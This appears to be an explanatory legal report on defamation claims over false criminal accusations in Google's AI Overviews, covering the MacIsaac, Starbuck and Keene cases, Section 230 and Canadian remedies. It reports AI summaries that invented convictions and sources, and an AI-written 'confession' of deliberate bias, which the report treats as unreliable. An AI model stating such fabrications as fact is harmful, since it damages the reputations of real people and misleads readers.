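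That is a reasonable argument, though no American court is known to have accepted it after a trial. Google could answer that a newspaper can delete a false sentence from its website, whereas a language model has no single sentence to delete and its next answer may contain an accusation nobody has thought of. But a company can limit what its software writes about one person. In 2024, users found that ChatGPT would not produce certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had falsely said was convicted of bribery. Blocking a name is a crude solution because it also removes true information about the person, but it makes it harder for a company to claim that it had no way of stopping the accusations.

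Starbuck also relied on an apparent confession by Google's AI, which he alleged had described a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but would not disregard it before anyone had examined the evidence, because the software might be able to review its own design. This argument is even less convincing than the one based on the number of users. A language model can write a confession that suits the question, and to write a true one it would need to have somehow learned its makers' motives.

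Finally, Adams counted the invented sources in Starbuck's favour, since courts have treated fabrication by human authors as a sign of actual malice. The comparison is weak because a reporter who makes up a source knows it doesn't exist, whereas Starbuck still has to show that someone at Google knew what the software was inventing.

### Fear as a form of damage

Google's remaining objection was that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, should determine whether he had to prove damage. Delaware presumes damage for some especially serious defamatory statements, but the Tennessee Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that plaintiffs there must prove actual damage.

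Adams did not have to choose between the two states' laws. She found that emotional distress counts as damage in Tennessee even if the plaintiff has lost no money, and that Starbuck had described his distress in enough detail. He feared that someone might attack him or his family over the crimes the statements attributed to him. The assassination of Charlie Kirk, another conservative commentator, had made that fear worse, and Starbuck had also received death threats.

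MacIsaac described a very similar fear of going on stage. Ontario courts presume damage, so he would not have needed this fear to establish his claim, but it could have increased his award.

Adams denied Google's motion in full, so the case can proceed to discovery, when each side can demand documents and question witnesses. She did not find that Google defamed Starbuck, and wrote that she intended "no agreement with the truth" of his allegations. Delaware requires little of plaintiffs at this stage, so the ruling is better evidence of how easily such a case can start there than of how it will end. No later ruling in the case appears to be public.

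### Another AI Overviews case since July

A federal judge let part of James Keene's lawsuit go ahead in September 2026. Federal courts do not use Delaware's low standard, so his case may be a better indication of Google's difficulties. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) is the main account.

Keene's life was the basis for the television series *Black Bird*, in which a prisoner helps the FBI by befriending a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall. According to Keene, AI Overviews stated in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence, and later that the sentence was for murdering three women. Hall is serving a life sentence, so the software may have attributed his sentence to Keene. The two men don't share a surname, but articles about one often mention the other.

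Google argued in January 2026 that ordinary users would not take an AI Overview as fact because of its disclaimers, as Mealey's *Google* (2026) reported. Judge Thomas Durkin found that the parties disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared, so he could not resolve the point yet. Unlike *Starbuck*, this case definitely concerns the product that harmed MacIsaac. Google would probably have made the same argument about disclaimers in Ontario.

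Durkin treated Keene as a limited public figure, who must prove actual malice. Keene, like Starbuck, argues that Google had been told about the false statements. He says he complained to Google three times between May and late June 2025, and that the company privately apologised and blamed an unknown error by its AI. In an amended complaint of 14 October 2026, he alleged that an AI Overview again said he had been sentenced to life in prison on 15 June 2026, more than a year after he first complained to Google. He also added newer statements, including one from late September that called him a former drug kingpin.

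If Keene can prove this, his evidence that Google had notice would be much clearer than what Starbuck has disclosed so far, at least for the life sentence accusation, which reappeared after he complained about it. The kingpin statement is harder to challenge because Keene did go to prison for a drug offence, so Google could argue that it exaggerates something true.

He seeks at least US$2.5 million on the first page of the amended complaint, but a later passage gives the figure as "$250.000.000", with full stops instead of commas. Google had not responded to that complaint as of mid-October.

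### Whether Section 230 covers text written by AI

In *Starbuck*, Google based none of its three objections on Section 230, the statute it had cited when it first refused to remove the post about A.B. Section 230 shields an online service from liability only for information from "another information content provider", a term that covers anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing the information. The dispute is about whether a company that runs a language model helps create the model's output.

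Volokh and Jane Bambauer, another law professor, argue that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated text, according to the summary of their discussion in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). Their position fits the wording of the statute, because when Google's software invents a criminal record for Starbuck, no other provider supplied it. Justice Neil Gorsuch of the US Supreme Court suggested something similar at a 2023 hearing, remarking that AI can generate content that goes beyond selecting or digesting what others have written, and that such content would not be protected.

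Google's best argument comes from older cases about search results. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man searched for his own name and found a Google result that showed it just after the words "indecency with a child". The phrase belonged to a different case in the same list of Texas court decisions, and the excerpt had run the two together. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because the company had only shortened and displayed someone else's text automatically.

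The harm to O'Kroley was very similar to the harm to MacIsaac. Google could argue that an AI Overview is the same kind of automatic summary, only more fluent, and that the convictions in MacIsaac's summary came from newspaper articles. This argument would be strongest if the software had copied a misleading passage from a single page. Volokh's list includes two newer lawsuits over mischaracterisation rather than outright invention, and courts may find it harder to draw the line in such cases.

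But the argument is weak when applied to the summary about MacIsaac. O'Kroley's excerpt consisted of fragments with gaps between them, so a careful reader could see that they might not belong together. The summary about MacIsaac stated the convictions as fact, and Google's software apparently produced that accusation, even if the details of the crimes came from elsewhere. The Munich court used much the same reasoning to hold Google directly responsible, but no American appeals court is known to have ruled on this question for AI-generated text.

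### MacIsaac as an American plaintiff

If MacIsaac had lived in Tennessee and sued over the same events, he could probably have overcome a Section 230 defense. He also had better evidence than Starbuck that someone had read and believed the accusation. His main obstacle would have been proving actual malice.

An American judge would very likely treat MacIsaac as a public figure if he were as well known in the United States as he is in Canada. He could try to argue that he is a public figure only in connection with his music. Some public figures have to prove actual malice only over the subjects that made them prominent, and he had done nothing to invite a debate about sexual offences. But that argument would be hard to sustain because the press had covered his private life as well as his fiddling for years.

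In a US court, MacIsaac, as a public figure, would have needed clear and convincing evidence that someone at Google knew the summary was false or seriously doubted it. Unlike Starbuck and Keene, he is not known to have warned Google beforehand. Google has admitted that AI Overviews can misread web pages, but this shows only general knowledge of errors, which was not enough in *Walters*. On the public evidence, he would probably have lost, and Google would not have had to prove that it had been careful.

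If a judge had classed MacIsaac as a private person, his prospects would have been far better. He would have been in roughly the same position as Wolf River, because he could have cited a cancelled booking as evidence of harm and would have had to prove only negligence.

Ontario imposes neither requirement. In *Hill v. Church of Scientology*, the Supreme Court of Canada declined to adopt the *Sullivan* rule, partly because the judges thought it gave too little weight to reputation. MacIsaac could therefore have won in Ontario without evidence of what Google's staff knew.

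The American rule could still have affected MacIsaac if he had won. Under the SPEECH Act, a 2010 statute, American courts may not enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as much as American law does, or the defendant would have lost in the United States too. An Ontario judgment based on strict liability would probably have failed that test. MacIsaac would then have had to collect the money in Canada, which should have been possible because Google does so much business there.

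## July to December 2026: the withdrawal and the remedies left in Canada

MacIsaac ended his lawsuit on 29 July 2026. CBC News (2026) first reported the withdrawal on 18 August, in *Musician Ashley MacIsaac ends lawsuit over Google AI summary*, and The Canadian Press followed the next day. Ridder points out that notices withdrawing a lawsuit normally give no reasons, and neither MacIsaac, his lawyer nor Google is known to have explained the decision.

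### What a discontinuance does

Under Rule 23 of Ontario's *Rules of Civil Procedure* (1990), a plaintiff can discontinue a lawsuit without permission or consent until pleadings close, which is when both sides have finished setting out their positions in writing. The plaintiff serves a notice of discontinuance on every party that has received the claim and files it with the court. After pleadings close, the plaintiff needs either the court's permission (leave) or the written consent of all parties.

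MacIsaac probably didn't need anyone's permission to withdraw the lawsuit, because pleadings were probably still open. They stay open until the plaintiff replies to the defence or the ten days for a reply run out, and Google probably never filed a defence. A court can set aside a discontinuance that abuses its process, as Gardiner Roberts' *Ontario Court of Appeal upholds setting aside of a notice of discontinuance* explains, but nothing suggests that anyone objected to this one.

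A working group reviewing Ontario's civil rules has proposed letting plaintiffs discontinue at any stage without leave, according to Lerners' *A Faster, Simpler Way to End a Case in Ontario* (2026). The older version of Rule 23 appears to have still applied when MacIsaac filed his notice. The January amendments described in the Ontario Bar Association's *Amendments to R.R.O. 1990, Reg. 194 under the Courts of Justice Act* (2026) dealt with court locations and appeal forms. The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 275/26* (2026), filed two weeks after his notice, did not change Rule 23 either. The proposal would have made little difference to him if pleadings were still open.

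A plaintiff who discontinues a lawsuit does not automatically have to pay the defendant's legal costs. The defendant has 30 days to ask a court for them, which gave Google until 28 August. Slaw's *Defendants Need to Move Quickly for Costs* notes that a defendant can ask for some of its costs even when the plaintiff ends the case alone. No report mentions a request from Google. If Google had not filed a defence, it would have had less legal work to claim for.

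MacIsaac may be able to sue again. Under Rule 23, a discontinuance does not prevent a later lawsuit over the same events unless the parties' consent or the order granting leave provides otherwise. If he owed Google costs from the first case, a judge could pause the second until he paid them.

Ontario's general limitation period is two years from the day a person discovers the claim. MacIsaac learned of the summary in the week of 15 December 2025, so he would normally have until the same week of December 2027 to sue again. The time spent on his first lawsuit does not extend that period. The Libel and Slander Act's three-month limit seems unlikely to apply to AI Overviews, but if it did, a new lawsuit would be far too late, even though the first was in time. Another false summary would be a new publication with its own time limit.

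### Possible reasons for the withdrawal

The discontinuance was not a ruling for Google, and it is not reliable evidence of a settlement, although the parties may have settled. Lerners reports that many settled cases in Ontario end with the parties asking a judge for a dismissal order rather than with a notice of discontinuance. But before pleadings close, a notice is the simplest way to end a settled case.

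The court file might not reveal much about any settlement. Ontario requires mediation, in which a neutral person helps the parties negotiate, for most civil actions started in Toronto, Ottawa or Essex County, which includes Windsor. If the parties settle at mediation, the defendant has to file a notice with the mediation office. But the deadline for mediation is counted only from the filing of the first defence, and parties who settle privately do not have to disclose anything to the public and often agree to keep the terms confidential.

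MacIsaac could also have withdrawn without getting anything from Google. He may have lacked screenshots or witnesses to prove what people at Sipekne'katik had read. He or his lawyer may have decided that the case would take too long or was too likely to fail, since the losing side in Ontario usually pays part of the winner's legal costs. The two may have disagreed about how to run the case. He may have wanted people to stop associating him with the accusation, which reports about the lawsuit repeated. He may also intend to sue later or in Nova Scotia.

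A deadline may also have prompted the withdrawal. MacIsaac had six months to serve the claim, which was issued in February, so his time ran out in August. If he had not yet served Google, he would have had to decide that summer whether to go ahead.

No public evidence favours one of these explanations over the others. Ridder ends by mentioning MacIsaac's past financial difficulties but does not connect them with the withdrawal, and they are not a reason to think money explains it. The withdrawal also has no known link to the Delaware ruling against Google five days earlier, which would, if anything, have encouraged a plaintiff.

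### Reporting a false summary to Google

Someone who finds a false accusation in an AI Overview should save it before reporting it, because the text may be gone an hour later. A useful record includes the whole summary, the search terms, the date and time, the links, and copies of the linked pages. According to Bot Mutiny, James Keene alleges that an AI Overview attributed his supposed life sentence to Wikipedia, although the article did not contain that claim. To prove this, he would need the article as it stood at the time. Anyone else who saw the summary should also keep a copy as proof of publication.

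The quickest way to report the summary is to click the thumbs-down icon beneath it. Google's online form for reporting content that someone believes is unlawful is better for a false criminal accusation, because it lets the person explain what is wrong and attach proof. A criminal record check is the most useful proof, as it was for A.B.

Complaining to Google does not always get false statements removed. The ones about MacIsaac disappeared quickly, but he had gone public and reporters were calling the company. The Munich publishers and the doctor in Aachen complained privately and ended up in court.

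Removal also does nothing about people who have already read the summary. If an employer or concert organiser has acted on it, showing them the record check and the article about the other person may do more good than anything Google does. Sipekne'katik apologised without pressure from a court or regulator. But the person defamed can only show this evidence to readers they know about, and many will not know who read the summary.

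### Sending a legal notice

A legal notice is a letter in which the sender tells Google which statement is false, why it is false, where it appeared and what they want done. It should quote the summary word for word, include the evidence and set a date for a reply. The sender can hire a lawyer to write it but doesn't need one.

The letter's main value is that Google can no longer say it did not know. That would weaken a defence of innocent dissemination and, if Google ignored the letter, would support a claim for aggravated or punitive damages. The effect is clearest in Quebec, because of the ruling in *A.B.*, which the Supreme Court of Canada may still review.

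In Ontario, the letter should go out within six weeks after the person discovers the summary, in case a court applies the notice rule in the Libel and Slander Act. Meeting that deadline costs nothing extra.

A notice cannot force Google to act, and a summary can return in different words after Google removes one version. The letter should therefore ask Google to prevent the accusation from reappearing, as Keene says it did in his case, and not just to delete one sentence.

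### Suing for a smaller amount

Most people who lose a booking or a job over a false AI Overview would not need to claim as much as MacIsaac did. Ontario's Small Claims Court hears defamation claims and can award up to C$50,000, and people often represent themselves there. It cannot order Google to stop displaying something, but damages alone may be enough for a musician who lost one concert and whose name Google has since cleared.

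The Superior Court can award more and can order a defendant to stop repeating a statement, but it is slower and much more expensive. Canadian judges rarely make such an order before trial, because they do not want to suppress speech that may turn out to be lawful. They make exceptions when the words are clearly defamatory and no defence could succeed. A false claim that someone was convicted, disproved by a police record check, is about as good a case for an exception as a plaintiff could have. The Munich and Aachen courts issued early orders of this kind, and a similar order in Canada would help someone about whom a false accusation keeps reappearing.

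Ontario's proportionality rules limit a plaintiff's right to see Google's relevant documents. A judge considers whether producing a document would take unreasonable time or expense and whether the plaintiff could easily get it elsewhere. Google could argue that going through its records of individual searches would cost more than a small claim is worth. The judge's decision would probably depend on how precisely the plaintiff could identify the search, which is another reason to record its time and exact words.

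### The accuracy duty in federal privacy law

The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) governs how companies in much of Canada collect, use and disclose personal information in their business. It requires that information to be as accurate, complete and up to date as its purpose demands. It should also be accurate enough to minimise the chance that someone uses wrong information to make a decision about the person. A community cancelling a concert because of a false report of a conviction is an example of what this rule is meant to prevent.

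The Federal Court has already awarded damages under the Act for a mistake much like the one about MacIsaac. In *Nammo v. TransUnion* (2010), a credit agency had given a bank another person's bad debts as Nammo's, and the bank refused him a loan. The court found that the agency had breached the accuracy duty, but awarded him only C$5,000.

It is less clear how the duty applies to an AI Overview. A credit agency keeps a file on each person and can correct it, but Google's software may write a new summary for each search. Google could argue that there is no record to correct and that it warns users not to rely on the text, but both arguments seem weak. The Act covers disclosing personal information as well as storing it, and Google showed the information to people who were deciding whether to let MacIsaac perform. Google also changed its summaries about him, so it evidently has some way to correct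 them.

PIPEDA also lets people ask a company what information it has about them, and the company normally has to answer within 30 days. Someone who can't afford a lawsuit could use this to ask Google for copies of the summaries about them, though Google might answer that it kept none.

A complaint to the Privacy Commissioner is free and does not require a lawyer. The Commissioner investigates and issues a report, for which the Act sets a target of one year. Its recommendations are not binding. After receiving the report, the complainant can go to the Federal Court, which can award damages, including for humiliation, and order a company to change its practices.

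People in Quebec can also turn to the province's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, which can issue binding orders. Since September 2023, Quebec law has let people ask companies to de-index links attached to their names in some circumstances. That right was written for links, so it fits A.B.'s problem better than MacIsaac's, which arose from an AI Overview.

### The Commissioner's case against Google

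Federal privacy enforcement against Google has been slow. On 28 August 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Notice of application filed with Federal Court* (2026) announced that the Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, was asking the court to enforce recommendations from an investigation that had ended a year earlier. The case began in 2017, and Google spent part of the time since then arguing unsuccessfully in court that the Act did not apply to its search engine.

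The case is about news articles, not a false AI summary. Karadeglija (2026), in *Google sued by Canada’s privacy watchdog over ‘right to be forgotten’*, reports that the articles cover a criminal charge that prosecutors dropped. The person charged said the articles had led to social stigma, lost job opportunities and a physical assault. Dufresne's office found that Google had broken the Act by showing the articles in searches for the person's name, and recommended that it stop. Under that recommendation, the articles would stay online and people could still find them with other search terms.

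Google refused. It told The Canadian Press that courts should define any "right to be forgotten" and must balance it with the public's and the press's freedom of expression and access to information. Google has a serious argument, because the charge was real and readers may have a legitimate reason to know about it. Its argument would be much weaker if it were defending a false claim that someone had been convicted.

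In part of the application, Dufresne is asking the court to make Google remove, "if necessary", any related text in AI Mode that contains the disputed search results. This would stop Google's AI summaries from repeating what it had to remove from the links. Google has since combined AI Mode with AI Overviews, so the wording could apply to both. But the request depends on the articles being de-listed, and a ruling on it might not cover a summary that combines information about two people.

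The case could still help people in MacIsaac's position indirectly. If the court orders Google to comply, they could cite that order when Google rejects a recommendation. If Google wins on free expression grounds, the reasoning might not extend to false statements, but Google would have less reason to accept the Commissioner's recommendations.

### Speed, cost and results

| Route | Likely speed | Cost to the person | What it can deliver |
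|---|---|---|---|
| Google's reporting tools | Days or weeks, with no guaranteed result | Free | Removal or correction of the summary |
| Legal notice | Days or weeks, with no guaranteed result | Free, or a lawyer's fee | Removal, and proof that Google knew |
| Small Claims Court | Months, often more than a year | Court fees, and a lawyer if wanted | Up to C$50,000 |
| Superior Court | Often years, though an early order is possible | High, with a risk of paying some of Google's costs | Damages, internal documents and a binding order |
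| Privacy Commissioner | About a year, or much longer if Google resists | Free | A finding and recommendations |
| Federal Court, after the Commissioner's report | Probably a year or more on top | Court fees, and usually a lawyer | A binding order and usually modest damages |

The times are rough estimates, except for the Commissioner's one-year target, which the law sets. A person can use several routes at once. For most people, it makes sense to report the summary and send a notice on the same day, since both are cheap and the notice may help with any later claim. The privacy complaint suits someone who cares more about getting an official finding that the statement was false than about getting money. A person who has lost a lot of work will probably have to sue, because neither Google's tools nor the Commissioner can make Google pay.

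### Proposals to change the law

Two federal bills that might have affected these remedies died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Bill C-27 would have let the Privacy Commissioner issue binding orders, which would have made a complaint about a false summary much more useful. Bill C-63, on online harms, listed seven kinds of harmful content, including incitement to violence and intimate images shared without consent. It did not list defamation of an adult, and it regulated social media services, not search engines. Bill C-34, the online harms bill of 2026, would have to cover both defamation of adults and search engines to help someone whom an AI Overview falsely calls a criminal.

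In 2020, the Law Commission of Ontario made a proposal aimed more directly at defamation. It recommended that online platforms forward a complaint to whoever posted the words, and take the words down if that person did not respond. This could work well for a post like the one about A.B. But an AI Overview has no outside author to receive the complaint, so lawmakers would have to decide what Google itself must do about it.
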